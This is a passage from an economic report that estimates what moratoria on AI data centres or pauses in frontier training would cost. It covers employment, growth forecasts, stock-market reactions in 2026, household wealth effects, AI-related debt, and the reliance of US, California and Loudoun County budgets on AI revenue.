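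The effect is much larger locally. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) studied about 770 data centres using synthetic controls, comparing each place with a weighted mix of similar places. They found that a new data centre raised local private employment by 4% to 5% and information-sector employment by 22%. Some of those jobs may have come at the expense of neighbouring areas, so the national gain could be much smaller. But if a local official cancels a project, the area misses out on the jobs even if they stay in neighbouring areas.

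A halt to new building would not affect jobs in existing data centres, though those jobs are few. Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, made that point in an essay quoted by Axios.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that the use of AI has so far had small and mixed effects on employment, although they find some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. On that evidence, a halt would not save many existing jobs. This could change, because they expect most of the transition to lie ahead.

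### Forecasts of an AI bust

Forecasters have mostly studied what would happen if investors lost confidence in AI, which only partly resembles a government limit. In EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026), Neil Shearing of the forecasting firm Capital Economics estimates that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth. His colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely as long as demand for AI services stays firm. Because data centres take years to build, developers would have reason to finish projects they had started, so the slowdown would be gradual.

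That reasoning would apply to a moratorium that stopped only new permits, but not to one that closed existing building sites. Brown also treats falling share prices as a separate danger to consumer spending, while Furman's half-point loss includes their effect, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

In its main forecast in October 2026, the IMF already assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate. It still expected the US economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to Kurtenbach (2026), *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. An IMF official said the risks to that outlook included a fall in AI-related share prices, rising bond yields and cyberattacks. In January the IMF had estimated that a sharp reassessment of AI profits could take roughly 0.4 percentage points off growth, according to *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk* (MIT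 Sloan Management Review Middle East).

On 16 November 2026, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh described three possible futures (quoted in Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). In the best one, AI raises productivity, and workers and owners both benefit. In another, growth stays above its long-run average but automation raises unemployment. In the last, AI disappoints, share prices fall and unemployment rises more. He said the economy would eventually recover, "but without the productivity gains".

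Warsh gave no probabilities and called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). In his automation scenario, unemployment rises without any fall in GDP. Politicians could face angry unemployed voters while the national accounts showed a boom, and it would then be harder to persuade voters with the usual argument that growth requires unrestricted AI.

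| Forecast | What happens | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | Data-centre boom ends and AI share gains disappear | 75% import share; Fed adjusts rates gradually | US growth down about 0.5 points, then 0.25 |
| Capital Economics | AI investment pulls back | Demand for AI services stays firm; current projects continue | US growth down about 0.3 points; recession unlikely |
| IMF, January 2026 | Investors sharply lower their expectations of AI profits | A market correction follows | Growth down roughly 0.4 points |
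| IMF, October 2026 | AI demand moderates | Oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz resume by March | US growth of 2.3% in 2027 |
| Warsh's worst scenario | Returns disappoint and share prices fall | Stylised model, no probability given | Slowdown, higher unemployment, later recovery |

Most of these forecasts imply a slowdown. A recession would be more likely if losses spread through the financial system, and that risk has grown. Until recently the largest AI companies paid for nearly all their investment out of profits. In late 2025 their capital spending began to exceed the cash from their operations, and they raised more than $100 billion of new debt, according to the New York Fed (2026). They also committed to leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars that will not appear on balance sheets for years. A general model estimated on past data may not capture the effects of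 many of these contracts failing together.

Financial economists disagree about how serious this is. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), a panel of experts answered two questions, one about the size of the bet on AI and one about the way money circulates within the industry. Loretta Mester, a former president of the Cleveland Fed, agreed that the bet put the economy at risk, citing the hyperscalers' debt and suppliers that fund their own customers. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed, and said that war or a financial crisis was a greater danger than trouble in one industry. Darrell Duffie, also at Stanford, thought circular funding made the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT thought it made the system less fragile, because banks and pension funds don't bear the losses when chip suppliers lend to chip buyers.

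In a bust, customers want less AI than companies have built for. Under a moratorium on building data centres, customers would still want AI but no one could add capacity, so the owners of existing data centres could charge more and repay their debts more easily. A rule that stopped companies from using their existing data centres would make those debts harder to repay.

### Taiwan and South Korea

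The United States imports much of the equipment for AI investment, so a pullback would do less harm to its own economy but would put its suppliers at risk. Shearing expects Taiwan and South Korea to be hurt more than the United States. In earlier booms the United States made more of the equipment itself, and it suffered more when the dot-com boom ended.

Under Furman's assumptions, the extra spending equals 1.3% of American GDP. Imports make up about one percentage point of that, or roughly $330 billion a year, which is around a tenth of the combined GDP of Taiwan and South Korea. The two economies would lose less than this, because other countries supply some of the equipment and American chip designers keep part of the price, but their loss could still be several times the American loss as a share of GDP.

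Both economies have few alternative customers of that size. Kurtenbach reported that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment. The IMF's strongest performers in 2026 were countries with deep ties to the AI hardware supply chain and little exposure to energy prices, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). An American president who halted construction would therefore impose much of the cost on people who cannot vote in American elections. An international agreement would be harder because it might need support from governments whose voters had much more to lose.

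### What a year's delay would cost

The estimates above all exclude the productivity gains that a limit might delay, and forecasts of those gains vary enormously. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth over the medium term. Financial News (2026) noted that this depends on the productivity gains materialising. According to the Minneapolis Fed, a few economists have explored models in which annual growth exceeds 70%, but the Fed places these models in the "fantastical future".

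The data do little to narrow the range yet. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, but they find small effects so far and attribute most of the recent pickup to earlier causes. Furman sees signs of a gain only "if you squint".

The IMF's range is enough for a rough calculation. Suppose the American economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and by 2% plus *g* with it, and a limit postpones AI's contribution by one year. In the year of the delay, output grows by 2% and ends up about *g* per cent lower than it would have been. Growth then returns to the faster rate, but the economy remains one step behind:

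output with delay ÷ output without delay = 1.02 ÷ (1.02 + *g*/100) ≈ 1 − *g*/100

American GDP is about $33 trillion. At the low forecast of 0.1 points, the delay would cost about $33 billion a year, or roughly $100 per resident. At the high forecast of 0.8 points, it would cost about $260 billion a year, or a little under $800 per resident. Over ten years, the totals would be about $330 billion and $2.6 trillion, ignoring GDP growth and the lower value of money received later. A two-year delay would cost about twice as much.

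At the high forecast, the annual loss is larger than the 0.6% of GDP that Furman attributes to the buildout and the stock boom. It would also last longer, because lower interest rates can revive demand but cannot replace missing inventions. Yet incomes would still rise by 2% in the year of the delay, and no household would see its income fall. Voters would be forgoing a gain, which they could see only if another country went ahead.

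The calculation assumes that the economy never catches up. If researchers used the year to make models safer and more reliable, companies might adopt them faster afterwards, which would shrink the gap. The gap could widen, however, if AI speeds up research. If AI raised growth to 70%, a year's delay would leave output 40% lower than it would have been. People who expect such growth have a much stronger economic reason to oppose delay, but they also expect a more powerful and possibly more dangerous technology.

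### Stopping construction or slowing training

A ban on building data centres would eventually reduce productivity as well as construction work. Companies use data centres for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). As demand grew, a fixed number of data centres would make all three more expensive. Hospitals or accountants using a model released years earlier could pay more because of a rule meant to limit future models.

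A limit on frontier training alone could instead free computing capacity for customers. It would delay the gains from better models, but companies could still get more out of existing models. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. If half of next year's productivity gain came from the spread of existing models, a one-year training pause would cost about half as much as in the example above.

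Training limits could still cause an immediate loss through the stock market. In Furman's simulation, the buildout accounts for about 0.3% of GDP and the rise in AI share prices for roughly another 0.3%. A training pause that wiped out those share gains but stopped no construction would therefore reduce GDP by roughly 0.3%, about as much as if data-centre spending returned to its old trend and share prices didn't change.

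## What share prices and household wealth show

In Furman's simulation, rising AI share prices added about as much to GDP as building data centres did. Share prices also react to a proposed limit immediately, long before the electricians who wire data centres lose work. In autumn 2026, investors twice had to guess what a slower AI industry would be worth, and their guesses are some evidence of who would lose from a limit.

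### Who owns AI shares

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, weighted by market value. In October 2026, 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the index's value, according to the market analyst Bianco (2026) in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*. His list, taken from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan, has 29 companies that work directly on AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Among the earlier booms he compares, only the nineteenth-century railways reached a larger share of the market. The list somewhat overstates the index's dependence on AI because it includes the whole value of companies such as Meta, which still earns most of its money from advertising.

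A Bloomberg analysis from early November found that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made up about 8% of the index. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together made up about another 15%. The index had gained nearly $32 trillion in value since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and ten AI-related companies accounted for more than half of that gain, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's findings.

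*Will Artificial Intelligence Do More Harm Than Good for U.S. Growth?* (Patterson and Thakker, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) reports that more than 60% of Americans own US shares. Ownership rises steeply with income. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of family finances, about a third of families in the lower half by income owned shares, including through retirement accounts, compared with more than nine in ten families in the top tenth. The amounts owned are even more unequal, with the wealthiest tenth of households holding well over four-fifths of household-owned shares.

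Many people own shares only through a pension. Bloomberg reviewed more than 70 pension funds and found that they held about 44% of their share portfolios, or $610 billion, in technology companies. In a traditional pension, the employer promises a fixed income and must cover any shortfall, so a retiree may never notice a bad year. In a 401(k), the most common workplace retirement account, the worker bears the loss and can see it the same day. Someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund has about $49,000 in Bianco's 41 companies. If those fell by 20% and everything else held steady, the account would lose almost $10,000.

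A fall in AI shares would therefore cost a majority of voters something, but most of the losses would fall on a wealthy minority, who also give more to campaigns. More people are also gaining a stake in the AI developers themselves. SpaceX, which has its own AI business, raised a record $86.2 billion in its first public share sale in 2026. Anthropic followed with an even larger sale in November, and OpenAI plans one for 2027. Before the SpaceX and Anthropic sales, a pause in training would have hurt mainly private investors in these companies, but ordinary savers now own part of both companies too.

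### From share prices to household spending

People spend more when their shares or houses gain value and less when they lose it, which economists call the wealth effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S* works through an example. It starts from the ratio of share prices to company profits, which stood at about 40, higher than at any time except around the peak of the dot-com boom. Suppose the ratio fell to 30, slightly above its average for 1989 to 2019, because prices dropped and profits stayed the same. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, and the usual estimate is that they cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar they lose:

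$40 trillion × ¼ = $10 trillion of lost wealth

$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion less spending

The institute puts this at 0.65% of GDP, which it thinks would probably not push an otherwise healthy economy into recession, though it would slow growth considerably if it all came in one year. Relative to the size of the economy, the lost wealth would be about half of what households lost in the housing and stock market crash of 2006 to 2009. Much of that loss was in housing, and a dollar of housing wealth affects spending at least twice as much as a dollar of shares.

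Other estimates are higher. Patterson and Thakker calculated that a $2.25 trillion gain in the value of Nvidia and the largest cloud companies would add $63 billion to $112 billion to household spending over one to two years, or roughly three to five cents per dollar. They call the underlying estimates conservative. At those rates, a $10 trillion fall would cut spending by about $280 billion to $500 billion, or 0.8% to 1.5% of today's GDP. The institute says that quickly losing about one percentage point of growth could come close to causing a recession, a lower threshold than Bivens's presentation implied. A loss at the top of the range could therefore cause a recession if it all came within a year, even if no data centres were cancelled.

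Growth could slow without a fall in share prices. Bigot and Espic (2026), cited on the blog Econbrowser, attribute about half of the 2% growth in consumer spending in 2025 to rising wealth. If household wealth stopped rising faster than inflation, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower, according to a calculation on the blog. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 between June and December 2026 would have been enough to keep wealth flat for the year.

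These figures all apply to a lasting change, because households adjust their spending over a year or two. They also apply to the whole market, while an AI limit would remove only the part of share values that depends on what it forbids. The size of that part changes with investors' mood. A training pause imposed after a crash would destroy much less wealth than the same pause imposed at the peak, because the crash would already have wiped out most of the value investors had placed on future profits.

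### The call to slow down in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him over the weekend. Stock markets were closed, so investors could first respond on Monday morning, which makes that day a kind of natural experiment. The White House rejected the idea, so investors were pricing in only the possibility of limits.

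Investors sold some AI-related shares but not others. On Monday morning, Nvidia fell by more than 3%, and three other chipmakers, Intel, AMD and Marvell, fell by 5% to 6%, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*. Companies that rent out AI computing also fell. But Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by about 1.4%, even though all three were spending enormous sums on AI.

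Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt the sellers of AI equipment far more than the buyers. Nvidia's revenue comes from its customers' capital spending. If AI stops improving so quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop adding data centres and "just digest what they have". They would keep earning money from existing capacity while their costs fell. Amazon did something similar after the pandemic, when it cut back on building warehouses and kept using the ones it had, and its cash flow surged.

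No buyer can safely do this alone, because a rival that kept building might win its customers. Luria said that either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow down. A law that bound all of them would remove the danger of falling behind, so on this account the big cloud companies have less reason to fight a limit than their size suggests. Firm opposition would come from chipmakers, companies that rent out chips, data centre builders and makers of power equipment, along with the governments of Taiwan and South Korea.

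Dan Ives, another technology analyst, explained the same prices by arguing that Meta and other developers would catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. If Luria is right, Meta should be fairly comfortable with a limit on everyone, but if Ives is right, it should want one that binds only the leaders. Amazon's shares fit neither account very well. They fell by about 1.6% that morning, even though Amazon has been the largest spender among the big technology firms and so had the most to save. Its large stake in Anthropic may be one reason, although Alphabet owns a stake too.

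Those were morning prices, and the market later calmed. Nvidia closed down 3.4%, but the S&P 500 lost only 0.5%, and more of its stocks rose than fell, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). Software companies that had suffered from fears of AI competition did well, with Autodesk up 7.8% and Intuit 5.5%. The technology sector closed down 1.67% and communication services closed up 2.79%, according to *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026). Alphabet and Meta dominate communication services, so they very probably kept their gains. Microsoft is in the technology sector, so its sector's figure doesn't show whether it did too.

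Several other things happened on the same day. Brent crude oil came close to $110 a barrel before settling at $105.68. The interest rate on ten-year government bonds touched 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate that Wednesday. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027. That disappointed its early investors, including Japan's SoftBank, so the 10.7% fall in SoftBank's shares is hard to interpret.

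Oil and interest rates affect nearly all companies, though, so they do not easily explain why Nvidia fell while Alphabet rose. The gap between the two is better evidence about AI than the fall in the index. To isolate the effect of news on a share price, economists usually subtract the change they would expect from the overall market's movement. If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as far as the index, a 0.5% fall in the S&P 500 would account for one percentage point of Nvidia's loss, leaving 2.4 points to attribute to the weekend's news.

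Even that remainder does not measure the cost of a limit, because investors thought one unlikely. A share price reacts roughly like this:

change in price ≈ change in the probability of a limit × loss if the limit comes

A 2.4% fall implies that Nvidia would lose about 24% of its value in a serious slowdown if the weekend raised the probability of one by ten percentage points, and 48% if it raised the probability by only five. Luria doubted that the companies would slow down, since none had announced a halt to training. The small fall therefore does not show that investors thought a limit would cost little.

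The fall did not last long. The S&P 500 lost another 0.52% on Tuesday, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed to the expected rate rise. On Friday, the index was still up 11% for the year and Nvidia was up 18%, according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). The Nasdaq, which includes many technology companies, reached a record in October.

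### The fall after the midterm elections

The second test involved actual rules. On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Voters in ten states also decided 41 ballot measures on data centres and supported some form of restriction or ban in all but one, according to *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026). In Texas, the new governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised an immediate moratorium on approvals until the state had protections for electricity and water supplies. Wells Fargo estimates that Texas has 27% of the country's planned data-centre capacity.

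On Wednesday, the pattern looked like September's. The S&P 500 rose by 1.6%, helped by a sharp fall in oil prices. Some of the largest technology companies gained, but the electricity producer Vistra fell by 14% and Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, by 13%, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, also fell heavily. Gioino points out that a slowdown in Texas permits would hurt such firms before it reached their main customers, the big cloud companies.

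The S&P 500 fell 4.4% on Thursday, its worst day since April 2025, while Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%, according to the Associated Press' *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). The "Magnificent Seven", a group that includes Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, lost about $1 trillion in combined market value. Estimates of the total loss ranged from more than $2 trillion to about $3 trillion. If households cut spending by two cents for each dollar of wealth lost, a lasting loss of $3 trillion would reduce their spending by $60 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP. The actual reduction would be smaller because foreigners and institutions own many of the shares.

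Luria's argument does not explain why shares in the companies that buy chips also fell. Investors may have distinguished between a company that stops building because its rivals have stopped, which can start again when demand picks up, and one that cannot build because it lacks permits. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) notes that Meta and Alphabet need more data centres to keep developing their technology.

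The election may also explain less of Thursday's fall than the headlines suggested. Investors had already known the results for a full trading day, and had bought shares in response. Asian markets then dropped overnight, the chip designers Arm and Qualcomm fell after weak earnings in the technology sector, and oil rebounded. The Associated Press also reported that AI shares had been swinging for months because expensive borrowing might slow construction. November's fall is weaker evidence than September's of what a limit would cost, even though it was much larger.

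President Trump wrote within hours that the market had crashed because Democrats "had a big Tuesday" and told Americans that their 401(k)s had fallen as a result. Voters therefore did not have to work out whom to blame. Soon afterwards his economic adviser Kevin Hassett told reporters that the economy could thrive even if data-centre construction slowed, according to *AI丨美白宮顧問:即使數據中心建設放緩 經濟仍能蓬勃發展* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. Hassett was trying to reassure investors, but his remark undercuts the claim that the country cannot afford restrictions.

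Prices recovered quickly at first. AMD regained about 11% on Friday, and by 11 November the S&P 500 had made up nearly all of its loss and was within 2.6% of its record, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026). All of the new restrictions were still in place, so investors had decided either that the rules would be mild or that they had overreacted, as Ives had told Newsweek.

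A bigger fall followed the next week, and it had less to do with limits. Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in five days. Lang and Goldfarb (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout on Wall Street*, mention the public backlash against data centres, but also the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and the poor performance of Anthropic's new shares. Meta and Microsoft, havens in earlier AI scares, offered no safety this time (Dow Jones, *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount*, 2026).

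| Day in 2026 | Main AI news | Nvidia | Largest buyers of AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | Industry leaders call for a slower pace | −3.4% | Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta up in the morning, Amazon down |
| 4 November | Election results and ballot measures | About −3% | Some rose |
| 5 November | Fear of data-centre rules, costly borrowing, weak earnings | −9.3% | Fell |
| 20 November | General loss of confidence in AI | −14% | Fell |

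Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the S&P 500 lost 11.6% between 6 October and 20 November, according to a chart in Bomey (2026), *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. If households' $40 trillion of shares fell in line with the index, they lost about $4.6 trillion. If prices stayed down and households cut spending by two to five cents for each dollar lost, spending would eventually fall by about $90 billion to $230 billion, or 0.3% to 0.7% of GDP. Choe (2026) reported in *Nvidia and other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover more* that AI shares were recovering some of the loss by 1 December.

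This damage happened without a national limit on AI. That makes the politics of limits harder to predict, because a government that introduced one now would put less wealth at risk but could easily be blamed for the earlier losses.

### How debt raises the cost of waiting

Luria's argument depends on the big cloud companies being free to stop spending. They become less free to do so as they borrow more and sign more long contracts.

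Suppose a developer plans a $10 billion data centre and intends to borrow 80% of the cost. If a government bans construction before work begins, the investors keep their money and miss out on a profit. If the ban comes halfway through, the developer has already spent $5 billion, of which $4 billion came from lenders. The unfinished building might sell for $2 billion, which would go to the lenders. They would lose the other $2 billion, and the shareholders would lose their whole $1 billion. A year or two of building therefore turns part of the ban's cost from a forgone profit into a realised loss, and the creditors know exactly how much they are owed.

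Contracts have a similar effect. A cloud company may agree to rent a data centre for 15 years before it is built, and the owner then borrows against the lease. If a limit leaves the cloud company with no use for the building, either it keeps paying rent or the owner's lenders lose money. The hundreds of billions of dollars in leases that the New York Fed described therefore reduce the savings Luria expects from a slowdown.

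The borrowing is growing fast. Bloomberg found that technology companies issued $296 billion of investment-grade bonds, the safer kind, between January and 12 October 2026, making them the largest borrowers outside finance. They also accounted for a record 19.7% of new high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is likelier to default. That share had nearly tripled since 2025, mainly because of data centres. Other projects rely on private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks or the bond market. Pension funds and insurers supply much of that money. Most of these loans don't trade on an exchange, so losses on them can take months to become known.

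Whether losses spread depends partly on how investment is financed. The Economic Policy Institute compares the crashes of 2001 and 2008. Dot-com companies had mostly raised money by selling shares, so when one failed, its shareholders lost their money and the damage largely stopped there. The housing boom was financed by debt, and each default left another lender unable to pay its own debts. When the institute made this comparison, AI companies were still paying for most of their investment out of profits, and it saw little danger of a similar chain of defaults. The bond sales of 2026 make that judgement less reassuring, although the largest borrowers still have very profitable businesses outside AI.

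Lenders would not oppose every limit. A ban on building data centres would make existing ones more profitable, so funds that had lent against finished ones might welcome it. Lenders to half-built projects would fight it unless it allowed those projects to be finished. That exemption would somewhat delay the ban's effect, but it would prevent many of the realised losses and the strongest complaints about them.

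Most of the spending has not happened yet. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of building by 2032, which according to Brookings would be a larger boom relative to the economy than those in railways, highways or telecommunications. By Morgan Stanley's figures, the five biggest spenders will have invested about $1.2 trillion of their own in 2025 and 2026. The two totals do not cover exactly the same things, but they suggest that well over three-quarters of the projected building is still ahead. If a government restricted building now, investors would mostly lose profits they had hoped for. By 2030, on the same projection, trillions of dollars more would be committed to construction, chips and loans, and a rule that made those assets useless would cost pension funds and insurers money they had already lent.

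## How far public budgets depend on AI

Most governments own few AI shares, but they tax AI shareholders and AI companies' profits, employees and buildings. Depending on what a government taxes, an AI limit could cost it anywhere from almost nothing to a large part of its revenue.

### How AI money becomes tax revenue

People who sell shares for more than they paid owe tax on the difference, called a capital gain. Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, which are taxed as wages on the day the employee gains full ownership. An engineer who receives 1,000 shares has $100,000 of taxable pay if they are worth $100 each that day, but $50,000 if the price has halved.

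The boom raises corporate tax from companies that sell chips, but for now it lowers the tax that their customers pay. Since 2025, federal law has let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose the cloud companies buy $400 billion of servers. If they had to spread the cost evenly over five years, they would deduct $80 billion in the first year. Deducting the full cost at once cuts that year's taxable profit by another $320 billion and, at the 21% federal rate, their tax bill by another $67 billion. They pay that back in later years, when they have no deductions left for those servers. A halt to server purchases could therefore raise corporate tax from these companies at first, as long as they stayed profitable.

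Payroll taxes pay for much of Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and health programmes for older people. The Social Security tax applies only up to a yearly earnings cap, so paying extra shares to an engineer who already earns more than the cap adds nothing to Social Security revenue. Payroll tax revenue depends mostly on how many people have ordinary jobs, and would fall most if AI replaced workers.

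Local governments collect property tax on data centres, and in some states the tax covers the servers as well as the building. But many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax to attract construction. In Northern Virginia, where the sales tax is 6%, a company that buys $2 billion of servers saves $120 million through the exemption, and it saves more whenever it replaces them.

### The federal government

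The Treasury does not record receipts by technology, so its accounts do not show AI's share. Individual income taxes supplied 52% of federal revenue in the first part of fiscal year 2026, and corporate taxes about 6% (Bove 2026, *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*). Payroll taxes supplied most of the rest.

The internet boom of the 1990s raised annual federal revenue by 2.2% of GDP, mainly through capital gains taxes, according to earlier Brookings research that Bove cites. That gain disappeared within a decade. At today's GDP, a gain of that size would be worth about $725 billion a year. If AI has added even a third of that, a crash would cost the Treasury more than $200 billion a year, which it could borrow.

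Official projections include very little future growth from AI. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* At that rate, a one-year delay would lower GDP by $33 billion a year. Federal taxes take roughly 17.5% of GDP, so revenue would fall by about $6 billion, compared with a deficit of around $2 trillion. Even if AI added 0.8 points a year, the top of the IMF's range, the lost revenue would be only about $45 billion. A member of Congress who wanted a short pause could fairly say that, on the official numbers, it would barely change the national debt.

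### California

California has much more to lose. The state expects income tax to supply about 62% of its general fund revenue in 2026–27, according to *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026) from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser. High earners pay much of the income tax, and many of them own technology shares or receive them as pay.

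Stock pay at ten large technology companies now brings California about $14 billion a year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026). That is 13% of the income tax that employers withhold from wages, up from 6% in 2023, and about 6% of general fund revenue. Some of this money would exist without AI, since technology companies paid employees in shares long before the boom. But stock pay accounted for nearly 40% of the growth in withholding in 2026.

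The $14 billion does not include Anthropic, whose stock market listing brought in about $1 billion in November alone. At most start-ups, employees do not fully own their shares until the company lists or is bought, so years of pay can become taxable on a single day. The Next Web explains that SpaceX's listing was harder to budget for because many employees already fully owned their shares and had paid tax on them. If a training pause lowered OpenAI's value or delayed its planned listing, California could lose revenue before the pause affected any construction jobs.

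Capital gains have brought in even more of the recent windfall. In May 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office forecast $25 billion more revenue than the governor's January budget had assumed, almost entirely because of income tax and the AI boom. The governor's Department of Finance raised its forecast by $16.8 billion and attributed about $13.5 billion of that to capital gains. It also assumed that capital gains would fall by 13% in 2026, from levels it called unsustainably high.

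The state has already committed much of this money. *The 2026-27 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2025) reported an $11 billion improvement in revenue over three years, but formulas in the state constitution directed more than $10 billion of it to schools, reserves and debt payments. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom relied on AI revenue to delay major cuts to health care, especially for undocumented immigrants. Patients who kept their coverage because of the boom could lose it in a crash, though they may never have owned shares.

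### How a fall in share prices becomes a budget gap

Capital gains fall faster than share prices. Someone who paid $60 for a share and sells it for $100 owes tax on $40. If the price drops by 20% to $80, the taxable gain drops by half. Many owners will also put off selling, or sell other shares at a loss to cancel out their gains.

The main forecast in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) already allows for some risk of a market downturn. It shows a deficit of $2 billion at the end of 2027–28, growing to about $15 billion a year from 2028–29. Yu reported that the annual deficit would reach $35 billion by 2028–29 if share prices crashed during 2027. The table uses that figure and the May income tax projection to show roughly how much income tax the state would have to lose for the deficit to grow that large.

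| Step in 2028–29 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Income tax the state expects | $149.6 billion |
| Loss if income tax comes in 22% lower | $33 billion |
| Part of the loss that lowers required spending on schools and community colleges (40 cents per dollar) | $13 billion |
| Loss left for the rest of the budget | $20 billion |
| Deficit without a crash | $15 billion |
| Deficit after a crash | $35 billion |

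The deficit would grow by only $20 billion because the constitution ties school funding to state revenue. Schools and colleges would lose the other $13 billion, so the deficit understates what residents would lose.

In 2022, the S&P 500 fell by 19% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq by 33%, according to the California Department of Finance. These falls and rising spending both contributed to the budget gaps that California legislators then had to close after record surpluses, which were $27 billion in 2023–24 and $55 billion in 2024–25. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) considers the 2022 declines mild by historical standards, and warned in May that a repeat of the dot-com crash could cost the state $100 billion in revenue.

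California's constitution requires a balanced budget every June, and nearly every other state has a similar rule. Legislators can use reserves and some borrowing, but the state's main reserve was only about $14 billion in the 2025 outlook, less than half of one year's deficit after a crash. Once those options ran out, they would have to cut services or raise taxes, possibly during a recession. Gabriel Petek, who heads the Legislative Analyst's Office, told reporters that closing even the $15 billion gap would mean undoing essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20. The alternative was a new tax bigger than the existing one on top earners. The federal government could sell more bonds and keep paying for pensions and health benefits without Congress having to choose what to cut.

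A fall in AI share prices would affect a governor's budget sooner than a president's, but a governor has less power to prevent one. California's revenue depends on the value of the companies based there, wherever they build their data centres. A ban on building data centres in California would therefore cost the state budget little, while a national pause on AI training could cost it billions.

Optimistic budgeting makes an AI limit look more expensive. Newsom's January budget put the deficit at roughly $3 billion, compared with the $18 billion that legislative analysts forecast in November. The gap arose mainly because Newsom's budget ignored the risk of a market downturn, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026). A state that assumes its gains will last will have to cut more when they end, whether an AI limit or a change in investors' views ends them.

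### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. County administrator Tim Hemstreet said the industry generated 38% of the county's general fund revenue, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, an opinion piece, puts the industry's share of property tax revenue at almost half. It quotes the county's estimate that data-centre land and buildings were worth $41 billion, including $16 billion from growth in 2024.

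Loudoun taxes land and buildings at $0.805 per $100 of value and data-centre equipment at $4.15, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). A dollar of servers yields about five times as much tax as a dollar of buildings. But servers lose their taxable value within a few years, so the county relies on owners to keep replacing them. A moratorium on new buildings would not remove this revenue, but a rule that reduced demand for new chips would slowly lower it.

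The county's spending has grown with the boom. Departmental budgets rose by an average of 10% a year in fiscal years 2023 to 2027, up from 8% in the previous five, and the 2027 budget pays for 234 new staff positions. Neighbouring Prince William County may be becoming similarly dependent on data centres, which accounted for more than 90% of the growth in its commercial property values in 2025, according to its *FY2027 Budget* (2026). If the growth stopped, both counties would keep their existing data centres but would have to increase spending more slowly or raise taxes on homeowners.

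### South Korea

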